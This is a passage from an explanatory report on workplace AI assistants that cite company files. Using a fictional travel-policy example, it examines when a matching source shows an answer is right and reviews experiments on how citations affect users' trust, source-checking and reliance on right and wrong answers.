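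Suppose five people each look up the limit independently, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If four copy the first person's answer instead, the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 10. Copies add no evidence about whether the original is right, and they can't show whether someone has replaced it.

Counting sources can even favour the outdated rule, because staff may have copied the 2024 figure into many of the firm's files over two years, while the 2026 figure may appear only in the new policy.

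Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested how repetition affects small models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They asked about invented events, which the models couldn't know from training, and supplied up to five documents that each supported the right answer. Neither extra copies nor paraphrases of one document significantly improved the answers. Documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, improved them by 17% to 47%.

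Those documents were all correct, so the test doesn't show what happens when several documents repeat an error and another is correct. However, Ross and colleagues cite earlier research in which paraphrases of one claim changed a model's answer more easily than the same number of different documents. A system can reduce the risk from repeated errors by grouping copies and counting each group once.

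### Files that an AI wrote

Matching becomes circular when the assistant's own answers enter the files it searches. Suppose it wrongly tells an employee that the limit is 180 euros, and the employee pastes this into the notes of a planning meeting in 2026. The next person to ask gets the same answer with a link to those notes. The notes support the figure, but they only repeat the assistant's earlier mistake. If they are newer than the 2026 policy, a search that favours recent files would also rank them above it.

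*RAG Collapse* (2026) simulates this loop on public questions. A model answers from a set of references, cites them, and then expands its answer into an article. The article joins or replaces the model's references in the next round.

Such a loop may be hard to notice. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a web search experiment in which 67% of the available pages were AI-written. More than 80% of the material that reached the model was AI-written, yet the accuracy of its answers remained stable. Stable accuracy is good for users at that point, but an accuracy test alone wouldn't reveal how much the system had come to depend on AI-written text. The results may be different for company files.

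AI-written files can be accurate, and a careful summary of the 2026 policy could be useful. But an answer that matches both the summary and the policy is no better supported than one that matches the policy alone. Firms can label AI-written text when someone saves it, and have the assistant cite the original document rather than the AI-written version.

### When no source matches

The absence of a match can mean at least four things:

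- The model made up the answer, as with the limit of 170 euros.
- The answer is true, but nobody wrote it down in the firm's files. This could be a public fact, such as the Berlin hotel tax, or an unwritten habit, such as the travel office's practice of approving small overruns by phone.
- A document supports the answer, but the person asking has no permission to open it.
- The source is available, but the software missed it. For example, the answer may say "hotel" where the policy says "overnight accommodation".

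In tests of 2024 models, correct answers were common even when the retrieved text didn't support them. Joren and colleagues found that leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Sometimes a model knew the answer from training or used its own knowledge to fill a gap in the text. On yes-or-no questions, it could guess. Retrieved text also made the models more likely to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents but only 52% with them.

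Ideally, an assistant would recognise when the files don't contain an answer. GPT-5.4 did so on all 20 unanswerable questions in Sun and colleagues' test. In Lee and colleagues' test, which had 87 such questions, GPT-5.6 Sol recognised only 66% with 10 records and 72% with 50. Some of Lee and colleagues' questions were harder to recognise as unanswerable because they changed one detail of an answerable question. Similarly, an employee might ask for the hotel limit in Bern when the files cover only Berlin.

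Occasionally, a missing citation is a warning. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspected that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case marked as bad law. If so, omitting the citation while keeping the false statement made the error harder to find.

How much a missing match matters depends on the claim. A true statement about Berlin's taxes could easily come from the model's training, but one about the firm's own hotel limit almost has to come from a file, so a missing source is a much worse sign in that case.

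### How much a match should raise confidence

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the four cells of the table at the start of this section. Suppose an assistant gives 2,000 answers and 85% are accurate. A match appears for 95% of the accurate answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

| | Accurate | Wrong | Chance that the answer is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source matches | 1,615 | 180 | 1,615 / 1,795 = 90% |
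| No source matches | 85 | 120 | 85 / 205 = 41% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule:

P(accurate | match) = (0.85 × 0.95) / (0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.60) = 0.90

Overall, 85% of answers are accurate. The figure is 90% for answers that match the organisation's documents and 41% for those that don't. A missing match is more informative than a match because few accurate answers lack one. But discarding every answer without a match would lose useful information, since some of them are accurate.

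The result depends heavily on how often wrong answers match. If only 20% of them do, a match raises the chance that an answer is accurate from 85% to 96%, and no match lowers it to 26%. If 95% of them do, the same share as for accurate answers, the chance stays at 85% whether or not the answer matches.

Checking an answer against the files catches most invented figures but almost no outdated ones. As assistants get better at keeping to their documents, they should invent less, and a larger share of the remaining errors will match a source. Answers will be more accurate overall, but a match will be less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

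Magesh and colleagues' results can't show how often wrong answers have matches, because they graded sources only for correct answers. A firm can estimate this rate by having experts grade a random sample of answers, with and without matches. The sample has to be fairly large. If 85% of 300 answers are accurate, only 45 are wrong, and an observed match rate of 60% among those 45 could plausibly reflect a true rate between 46% and 74%. With the other rates held fixed, a matched answer would then have between an 88% and a 92% chance of being accurate.

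### When the document is the authority

Matching is most valuable when the document itself makes the answer true. A signed contract sets what the parties owe each other, and the travel policy in force sets what the firm will pay. An answer supported by the travel policy is almost certainly accurate if the assistant cites the current clause, the clause covers the employee's trip and no exception applies. A project report, by contrast, only describes events. If it wrongly records that a supplier has delivered, an answer that quotes it exactly will also be wrong.

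Even an authoritative document does not always settle the question, because a law may override a contract clause or the parties may have amended the clause by letter. These cases matter a great deal to a lawyer but will rarely affect someone booking a room.

When given up-to-date documents, the four open models tested by Ahmed and colleagues followed them in 97% to 100% of trials. A firm may therefore improve answers about its own rules more by maintaining its files than by using a better matcher. It could keep current policies in a separate collection, give each one an owner and validity dates, and have the assistant cite only that collection for questions about current rules. The 2024 policy would move to an archive for people with old claims, so an answer of 180 euros for next week's trip would no longer have a source to match.

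## How the sight of sources changes trust

An employee who reads "The limit is 180 euros" beside a link to the 2024 travel policy may believe the figure more because of the link. Researchers have shown people answers with and without sources and asked how much they trust each one. Sources often raise trust ratings, though only slightly in the largest experiments, and wrong links seem to raise them about as much as right ones. Ratings can fall when the display highlights weaknesses in an answer.

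### More trust in a half-wrong answer

In an early test at IBM, Do, Dugan and colleagues showed 104 employees an answer about Beyoncé's films (*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, 2024). About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it swapped the release years of *Austin Powers in Goldmember* (2002) and *The Fighting Temptations* (2003). The researchers placed a Wikipedia paragraph with the correct facts next to the answer and told participants to treat the paragraph as accurate.

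Participants first saw the answer and the paragraph without any marks, and rated their trust in the system at 2.63 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.40 when small numbers linked parts of the answer to sentences in the paragraph, and 3.23 when the relevant sentences were highlighted instead. The answer had not improved. It still gave wrong dates, and the numbers beside them linked to sentences that gave the right ones. Participants also found it harder to judge the answer's accuracy with the marks, rating how easy it was at 3.81 with either kind, compared with 4.29 without marks. Some said the marks overwhelmed or distracted them.

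The order of the displays may explain part of the rise in trust. Every participant saw the unmarked version first, then six designs that used colours or numbers to show how well each part of the answer agreed with Wikipedia, and finally the two source displays. The factuality scores in the six designs also raised average trust, to between 3.21 and 3.62. The 87 participants who had rated the answer's accuracy as middling or low trusted the system more once it flagged the errors, while the 17 who had thought the answer accurate trusted it less. Do and colleagues suggest that people trust a system more when it does better than they expected and less when it does worse.

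### Zero, one or five citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

| Citations shown | Average trust |
|---|---|
| None | 7.73 |
| One | 8.10 |
| Five | 8.17 |

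Ding and colleagues found that people shown one or five citations gave significantly higher trust ratings than people shown none, but five citations did not raise trust measurably more than one. Answers to factual questions scored 0.37 points higher than other answers, a difference about as large as the effect of citations. The study did not grade the answers for accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the extra trust was deserved.

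Some participants saw citations that the paper calls valid. Software found these by sending GPT-4's finished answer to Google and taking the top results. This is post-hoc matching without checking whether the pages supported the answer, and GPT-4 had not used the pages to write it. If GPT-4 had made a common mistake, Google might well have found pages that repeated it. The other participants who were shown citations saw random links, taken from earlier participants' questions.

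After adjusting for demographics, Ding and colleagues found that valid citations raised trust by 0.394 points compared with none, and that random ones scored 0.268 points lower than valid ones. Random citations therefore scored slightly higher than none:

0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126

This difference is too small to distinguish from zero, yet the paper's abstract reports that citations raised trust even when they were random. The paper's only direct comparison doesn't support this, and it covers only answers whose random citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations. That gap could easily be chance, and people who check citations may also be more doubtful to begin with.

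The experiment's design better supports the abstract's claim. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number, which they did for about one answer in ten. For the other answers, random and valid citations looked identical, so they should have had the same effect on trust.

That makes the 0.268-point gap between random and valid citations hard to explain. If checking alone had caused it, checked random citations would have scored about 2.7 points lower than valid ones, but their score of 7.55 is far too high for that. Chance differences between the people in the two groups are a more likely cause. The published analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten. If one person's ratings correlate at, say, 0.3, the margins of error nearly double. The gap between random and valid citations is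 then no longer significant, and the effect of valid citations compared with none is barely significant.

### Wrong links among right ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested wrong links on a much larger scale. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 4,927 people who broadly matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant read answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from Google's AI search summaries, and only the display around the text varied between groups. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with bias counted in reverse.

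| Display | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| General explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 (not significant) | +0.011 (not significant) |
| Text coloured by certainty | −0.157 | −0.179 |

Reference links raised trust by 0.091 points, only 1.5% of the scale's range. The effect is probably real, because when Li and Aral randomly reshuffled people between the groups, they got a difference this large only 3% of the time. Links raised trust more among people without a college degree and among those who didn't work in technology.

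In seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral replaced one link with a bad one for some participants. Trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad link. This difference was not distinguishable from zero, and the margin of error makes a fall of much more than 0.05 unlikely. Li and Aral conclude that links raise trust even when the links are wrong or invented. However, they changed only one link per answer, so they didn't test what happens when every source is invented.

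The type of bad link also matters. In five of the answers the link was dead, and in two it opened an irrelevant page. Links in a company assistant usually open, so the irrelevant page is the closer comparison. But with only two such answers, the estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be a rise or a fall of more than 0.1 points.

The two answers that Li and Aral left out of this comparison already contained errors. Google's summary of government policies to fight inflation included some that fight deflation, such as cutting taxes and spending more, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. A reader who opened the link would probably have found support for the claim and still been misled, as with the 2024 travel policy. Inflation was one of only three questions on which links significantly raised trust. One question is weak evidence, but it shows that links can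 raise trust in a wrong answer.

### Displays that expose a weak answer

Li and Aral coloured claims by certainty, using green for those with a valid reference and orange for those that conflicted with evidence online. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange. Trust was 0.338 points lower with orange alone than with both colours, so the orange marks probably caused most of the overall fall in trust. Li and Aral conclude that people trust an answer less whether its stated certainty is high or low, but they did not test green alone.

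A fall in trust is reasonable if the claims are disputed. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so it is unclear from the scores whether the colours made them doubt the disputed sentences.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested more directly whether a display can steer people towards better answers. They gave 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question. The better answer drew on relevant passages, while the weaker one either came from the model's memory or covered only one aspect of the topic. Workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with an explanation beside each answer.

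The explanations were always truthful. The better answer came with a list of supporting passages, links beside each statement, or a note that it covered several aspects of the topic. The weaker answer came with a warning, for example that it "has no traceable origin" or that it might miss important points.

Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, a worker switched from the weaker answer to the better one:

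| What the explanation showed | Switches to the better answer, out of 100 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Links beside each statement, or a warning that there were none | 27 |
| A list of supporting passages, or a warning that there was none | 23 |
| Whether the answer missed parts of the topic | 19 |

According to the paper, source attribution (the list of passages) had the strongest effect on trust, yet the links beside each statement caused more switches. A difference of four in 100 could easily be chance, and each type of explanation had its own set of questions, so the counts don't establish which works best.

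The explanations came close to telling workers which answer to choose, but in 135 comparisons the workers still preferred the weaker answer or neither. Their comments show they often favoured an answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Sources mattered more on factual questions, and one worker wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions". A question about a hotel limit is factual, so sources would probably matter to the employee. But the sample is small, and six of the 21 workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons.

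*PaperTrail* (2026) also found that a detailed display can lower trust. Its interface for questions about scholarly papers matches each claim in an answer to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the language model 0.44 standard deviations less with this interface than with a simpler one. They did not rely on the model measurably less, so a drop in trust ratings may not change what people do with an answer.

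### Studies that found little or no effect

The largest and newest experiment found hardly any effect from sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The screenshots had source icons below the answer, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither. Source icons led to slightly higher trust than a confidence percentage did, but not to significantly higher trust than no indicator.

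Participants were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 and of incorrect ones at 3.63, although one of the incorrect answers recommended watering a snake plant every day. After the researchers told them whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect, and trust in correct and incorrect answers differed by almost two standard deviations.

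*The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) reports that citations did not significantly affect trust in a chatbot on divisive political topics. Its 66 liberal and conservative participants each read six chatbot answers on topics such as abortion and gun laws, half of them with citations. Answers that agreed with a participant's politics raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.55 points out of 7 and in its morality by 0.97. A study this small would probably miss an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found. But the two results are consistent, since links did not significantly raise trust in answers on gun control, immigration or healthcare in Li and Aral's study either.

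In general, the larger experiments found smaller effects:

| Study | Participants | Change in trust with sources | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do and colleagues, numbered references | 104 | +0.77 (scale of 1 to 7) | 13% |
| Ding and colleagues, one citation | 303 | +0.37 (scale of 1 to 10) | 4% |
| Li and Aral, reference links | 4,927 | +0.09 (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.5% |
| Warren and colleagues, source icons | 5,151 | Not significant (scale of 1 to 5) | |

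Small studies often overestimate effects, and the order of the displays may have inflated the result at IBM. The differences could also be real, because Ding and colleagues' participants asked about things they wanted to know and could look at the web addresses, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw a still image of someone else's conversation.

### Why a link might raise trust

Ding and colleagues offer social proof, people's tendency to follow what others seem to do or approve of, as one explanation. A citation suggests that someone other than the chatbot agrees with the answer. If this were the whole explanation, five sources should raise trust more than one, but the difference was very small. Other people's approval does seem to matter, though. When Li and Aral told some participants what share of users had found an answer helpful, trust was 0.213 points lower for shares between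 5% and 35% than for shares between 65% and 95%.

Ding and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone means not monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. On this account, a citation reassures people because it lets them check the source, even if they never do. The employee may feel safe booking at 180 euros because the policy is one click away, and may never open it for the same reason.

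Do and colleagues suggest that people may also value seeing how a system reached its answer. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said a link makes it seem as if the AI "actually went in and did research". A link can give this impression even when the model never used the page, as the post-hoc citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment show.

A simpler possibility is that readers treat a link as a sign of credibility without analysing it further. Łajewska and Balog note that people often process such cues by mental shortcut, and Li and Aral call the effect a "veneer of rigor". Such a shortcut would explain why one citation raised trust about as much as five, and why a dead link barely reduced it.

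These explanations overlap, and none of the experiments separates them. A study could do so by comparing working links with unlinked source names. If people value the option of checking, the names should raise trust less than the links. The weak effect of Warren and colleagues' unclickable icons is consistent with this explanation, but it could have other causes.

### When sources guide trust and when they mislead

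The findings conflict less than they seem to. In Łajewska and Balog's study, a truthful warning distinguished the weaker answer from the better one, and people moved towards the better answer. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one without checking it, so a random citation could gain the same trust.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine chatbots and concluded that chatbot designs often reduce references to "static decorations".

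Łajewska and Balog also knew which answers were weak because they had made them weak on purpose. A working assistant would have to detect weak answers itself, and finding a source for an answer doesn't show whether the rule it states is outdated. An accurate link to the 2024 policy would make the wrong figure more believable, unless the display also showed that the 2026 policy has replaced it.

### Would the effect be the same with company files?

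The main experiments used public questions and mostly web sources, and none used documents that participants already knew. Nearly all the participants came from online panels or crowd-work sites. Do and colleagues recruited employees but asked them about Beyoncé. Li and Aral warned participants at the start that some information might be fictitious, which may have made them more cautious than usual.

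The effect could be larger or smaller with company files. Employees may trust a link to the firm's own travel policy more than a link to an unfamiliar website, and some may trust a tool more because their employer provides it. But employees who have often found outdated pages on the intranet may give less weight to a link to it.

Most participants also gave their ratings in a single session, without acting on the answers. Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral collected theirs in spring 2024, when fewer people were used to seeing citations in AI answers. Trust may change as people learn how often an assistant is right. Warren and colleagues' participants largely disregarded the indicators once they knew whether the answer was correct, and an employee whose hotel claim is refused might do the same. But the refusal may come weeks after the answer, or the firm may pay the claim without noticing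 the error.

*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) provides the closest test with familiar documents. It evaluates an assistant that fills in US college applications from the user's own profile, and 89% of evaluators said that citations to the profile increased their trust. The results are preliminary, and evaluators' own reports that citations increased their confidence are weaker evidence than a comparison of ratings with and without citations.

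## Whether people check sources, and which displays help them catch errors

An employee who opens the 2024 travel policy may notice the date and look for a newer version, but in most experiments people usually don't open the source. Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation number as a check. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 114 of the 197 people who saw citations never did. These figures may overstate checking, because hovering showed only a web address and some movements could have been accidental. Among people who saw five citations per answer, 58% hovered at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one, perhaps because five numbers make a larger target for the mouse.

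*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that recorded how often 308 US adults clicked on sources. They opened at least one source for 25.8% of the answers that had any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened one for every answer that had any and accounted for 57% of all the answers checked. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people talked through their reasoning on a video call, and they checked sources 64% of the time. Having a researcher watch probably made them more careful.

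### Click data from working products

Click rates from products in daily use are harder to interpret. Users of an AI tool that finds scientific papers clicked a link on at least 15% of its reports, according to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026). The paper treats clicks as a sign of success, whereas Ding and colleagues treat them as a sign of doubt. Both readings can be right, because someone looking for papers clicks to read one, while an employee who asked for a hotel limit already has the figure and would probably click only to verify it.

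Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data from 900 US adults to show that they clicked links in web search results less often when an AI summary appeared. Many of them presumably found what they needed in the summary.

No vendor of workplace assistants seems to have published click rates, though some products record clicks. The CustomGPT chatbot counts every citation it displays and every click, according to its help page *How are citations and links tracked*. A firm that uses such logs has to choose between measuring clicks per citation and per answer. If an answer has five citations and the reader opens one, the click rate is 20% per citation but 100% per answer. The logs also don't show when an employee checks an answer by asking a colleague.

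Some people want the source but can't easily reach it. In a forum post, *Add "provide link to source" capability when serving knowledge* (2025), a customer of the software company Moveworks complained that users had to click a citation number, then the citation, then "View Source". Many instead asked the chatbot for the link, which it failed to provide. This is one customer's account, but a low click rate may partly reflect such obstacles.

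### Does doubt lead to checking, or checking to doubt?

Participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that trust decreased "when participants checked the citations", which could suggest that checking lowered trust. Seeing the source may have made participants doubt the answer, but they chose whether to check, so those who already doubted it may have been more likely to look. Some people may also be more sceptical in general, and so both check more and give lower ratings.

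Ding and colleagues found that after someone hovered over a random citation, their ratings of the next few answers did not fall significantly. This suggests that checking did not cause much of the doubt, but the evidence is weak because a bad link might lower trust in one answer without affecting the next.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that checking does create some doubt. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. When the answer was right, people who opened a source gave ratings 0.25 points lower than people who didn't. When it was wrong, the gap was 0.79 points. If the doubt always came before people opened a source, the two gaps should be similar, unless people could sense which answers were wrong. More likely, some people opened a source and found that it contradicted the answer. An experiment could settle this by telling a random half of participants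 to open the source before giving a rating.

### Measuring reliance

Researchers measure reliance by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers and recording which ones they accept, since clicks on sources don't show whether people ended up with the right answer. The share of wrong answers accepted measures overreliance. The share of right answers accepted matters just as much, because a display can reduce overreliance simply by making people reject more answers, both right and wrong.

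Suppose the fictional firm tests a warning label on 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 + 4 = 80 |
| With the label | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 64 + 12 = 76 |

The label cuts overreliance from 80% to 40%, so employees accept eight fewer wrong answers. But they also reject 12 more right ones, so they make four fewer good decisions overall. The firm might still want the label if accepting a wrong answer does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is likely for questions about hotel limits, but not for questions about where to find a form.

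The result also depends on how often the assistant is right. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers and the same acceptance rates, the label would raise the number of good decisions from 57.5 to 70. Researchers often make half the answers wrong so that they can measure both kinds of error equally well. This makes displays that encourage rejection look better than they would with an assistant that is usually right.

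### Explanations and sources compared

Kim and colleagues used this half-and-half design, asking each of 308 participants eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta gave them answers, four of which were wrong. Theta's answer came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to search the web themselves. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so most participants had to decide whether to believe Theta.

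| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 58 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 64 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 79 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 82 seconds |

Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points, lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and added about 20 seconds per question. With sources alone, people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers and got 53% of all questions right, barely better than chance. The questions were unusually misleading, since people who saw only Theta's answers agreed with the wrong ones more often than the right ones.

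Sources alone would not be the best choice for an assistant that is usually right. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would get 69% of questions right with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Kim and colleagues make the same point without the calculation. These figures are a rough guide, because people might become less watchful with a more accurate model.

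Contradictions seemed to help people notice errors. Theta contradicted itself in three of its 12 explanations for wrong answers. In one, it stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

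### How sources can raise trust and still reduce overreliance

In the experiments described in the previous section, sources raised trust ratings even when the links were random or broken. Kim and colleagues' participants reacted similarly. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised their rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. They also became more confident in their own final answers, but fewer of them agreed with Theta.

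Sources can lead people to trust an answer more or to reject it, depending on how people use them. Most people don't open them, and may find an answer more credible just because it has some. A minority open the page, see that it contradicts the answer and change their minds. In written comments, 45 participants reported rejecting Theta's answer because the source contradicted it. Another 29 reported rejecting answers that came without sources, so people can also treat a missing link as a warning.

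When Theta was wrong, 63% of people who opened a source still accepted its answer. The other 37% answered correctly, compared with 24% of those who had sources but didn't open them and 20% of those who had none. People who opened a source also took about a minute longer than those who didn't. Since participants chose whether to open sources, some of the difference may reflect how careful they were to begin with.

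The benefit also depends on the source contradicting the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so a careful reader could discover Theta's mistake. But an employee who opens the 2024 travel policy finds the same 180 euros the assistant gave, which could make overreliance worse unless the employee notices the date. Kim and colleagues did not test links that support a wrong answer, although they warn that poor sources could make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

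### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant could prompt more people to check sources by expressing uncertainty. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, tested this with six people and 240 quiz answers. Half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure but", and half had a citation that led to an unrelated page. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with such a phrase and 30% of those without one.

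Participants who opened the source adopted 58% of the answers with a matching citation and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Across all answers, checked or not, the phrase expressing uncertainty lowered adoption from 63% to 57% when the citation matched and from 60% to 50% when it didn't. Sohn and colleagues conclude that uncertainty mainly discourages people from adopting answers with bad citations. But the two reductions differ by only about 3 points, which is far too small a difference to support that conclusion with 60 answers in each group.

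The figures are also odd because they imply that people who didn't open the source adopted nearly every answer with an unrelated citation, but only about 62% of those with a matching one. There is no obvious reason why people who hadn't seen the page would prefer the unrelated citations.

The phrase seemed to change behaviour as well as ratings. Sohn and colleagues don't report how much time the extra checks took. They also don't separate right answers from wrong ones, so they count someone who rejected a right answer because of an unrelated link as a success. They added the phrase whether or not the answer was right. Employees would probably learn to ignore "I'm not sure" if an assistant put it before every answer, but the phrase might be useful if the assistant could reserve it for doubtful ones.

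### Evidence for each claim

The interface in *PaperTrail* matches each claim in an answer to its evidence and also lists relevant claims from the source papers that the answer left out. Ordinary citations can't show these omissions. For the Berlin question, the list could include the higher limit during trade fairs, if the software had found that clause.

The 26 participants, all researchers or engineers at NASA, edited two drafts of about 300 words that an AI model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler interface for the other. In the simpler version, clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the exact source text. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

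reliance = 1 − number of word changes / number of words in the longer version

The count leaves out common words such as "the". Someone who changed 50 of 200 words would score 0.75.

PaperTrail lowered trust ratings from 4.22 to 3.68 out of 7, but did not lower reliance, which was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the simpler interface. It also scored lower for usability. New questions took about 90 seconds to process, although prepared questions had instant answers. More than half the participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote that they "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

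The reliance score may not reflect all of the benefit. PaperTrail marked the chatbot's answers, but the researchers counted changes to the draft, so participants had to apply what they learned from the marked answers to the draft. The score also counts keeping a correct sentence and keeping a wrong one as equal reliance. A person who checked the whole draft and rightly changed nothing would score 1, the same as someone who never read it.

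### Seeing what the search found

Citations list only the documents the assistant used, so users can't tell from them whether it missed a relevant one. VizCopilot, a prototype by Lee and colleagues, maps a company's files by topic and highlights those the search retrieved. Users can open files or drag a group into the chat to change what the model receives. In the Berlin case, an employee might see the 2024 policy highlighted and the 2026 policy beside it unmarked, and realise that the assistant had missed the newer one.

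Fourteen people who had used Microsoft's Copilot tried a plain chatbot and then VizCopilot, spending 15 to 20 minutes on each. They worked with the simulated files of a company with about 1,000 employees. The assistant repeatedly confused employees who had the same name, and 10 of the 14 participants caught this error by looking at the files in VizCopilot. With the plain chatbot, people tried to test answers by repeating or rewording their questions, which took a lot of time and rarely helped.

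These observations of behaviour don't establish that the map reduces overreliance. Lee and colleagues don't report how many people caught the name error with the plain chatbot, and everyone used VizCopilot second, after practising similar tasks. The map required a five-minute tutorial, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it can be overwhelming at first. Participants still tended to skip checking when a question felt simple, as a question about a hotel limit would to most people.

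Koghee (2026), in *Hands-on Retrieval Insight and Trust in Legal AI*, let ten law students adjust the search themselves, using passages from one court judgment. One setting controlled how closely a passage had to match the question, and the other the balance between matching keywords and matching meaning. The students tried to bring the passage with the answer to the top of the list. The default settings sometimes worked and sometimes needed adjusting. Koghee also demonstrated that no settings worked for one question.

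The students' ratings of their own understanding rose from 2.47 to 3.50 out of 5. Their trust rose only from 2.20 to 2.37, which could easily be chance. Nine of the ten said the exercise had made them more cautious. Koghee interprets this as better-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is. That may be true, but only the students' ratings and comments support it, because they never had to accept or reject an answer. Koghee doesn't report how long the exercise took. The exercise required individual guidance, so it is closer to a training session than to a display people could use with every answer.

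### A link to a file and a highlighted sentence

If the travel policy has 60 pages of 400 words each, reading it all at 240 words a minute would take an hour and 40 minutes. Nobody would do that to check a hotel limit, so an employee with only a link would have to search for "hotel" and might miss a clause about "accommodation". With the relevant sentence highlighted, the employee could read it in a few seconds. Adobe's *Review citations and source content* describes citations that open a file at the relevant content, and Kabra and colleagues' system at Bloomberg highlights the cited text.

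A link to the whole file lets the reader find out what kind of document it is, when it took effect and whom it covers, while a highlighted sentence lets them check whether the document contains the stated figure. Someone who looks only at the highlighted "150 euros a night" can easily miss the exception for trade fairs two paragraphs later. Participants in the VizCopilot study wanted help finding the right text, and one who distrusted the AI summaries asked the assistant to point to the exact file. Lee and colleagues suggest highlighting keywords to make close reading easier.

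None of these experiments compared a bare link with a highlighted sentence. Kim and colleagues gave people only links, and having to search a whole page may be one reason so many who clicked still got the answer wrong. PaperTrail's simpler interface showed the exact source text, so the experiment tested what claim-by-claim evidence adds to that. In the IBM study by Do and colleagues, highlighting made it no easier for people to judge an answer, but the source was a single paragraph, so they had little text to search.

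When an answer relies on an outdated rule, highlighting could make the error harder to catch, because it draws attention to the sentence that agrees with the wrong answer. Showing the document's title and status next to the highlighted text would reduce this risk, as long as someone at the firm had recorded that a newer policy replaced the document.

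## What has been seen in workplaces

Most experiments on trust and checking took place outside the workplace. The studies of people doing their own kind of work are mostly small, and they rely more on ratings and interviews than on records of what people did with right and wrong answers.

### What designers missed in AI tools

Yoon and colleagues held two workshops, with 42 user-experience designers in total, before they built TW-AI, the prototype that matches answers to a designer's own data. The first workshop had 27 designers with 6 to 37 years of experience, and the second had 15 with less than three years. The designers spent two or three hours redesigning Netflix's app with AI tools, then discussed the experience in groups.

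The biggest obstacle was that ChatGPT gave no evidence for its answers. One designer asked how anyone could verify them without sources. The experienced designers generally doubted the answers and wanted to check them, but often didn't know how.

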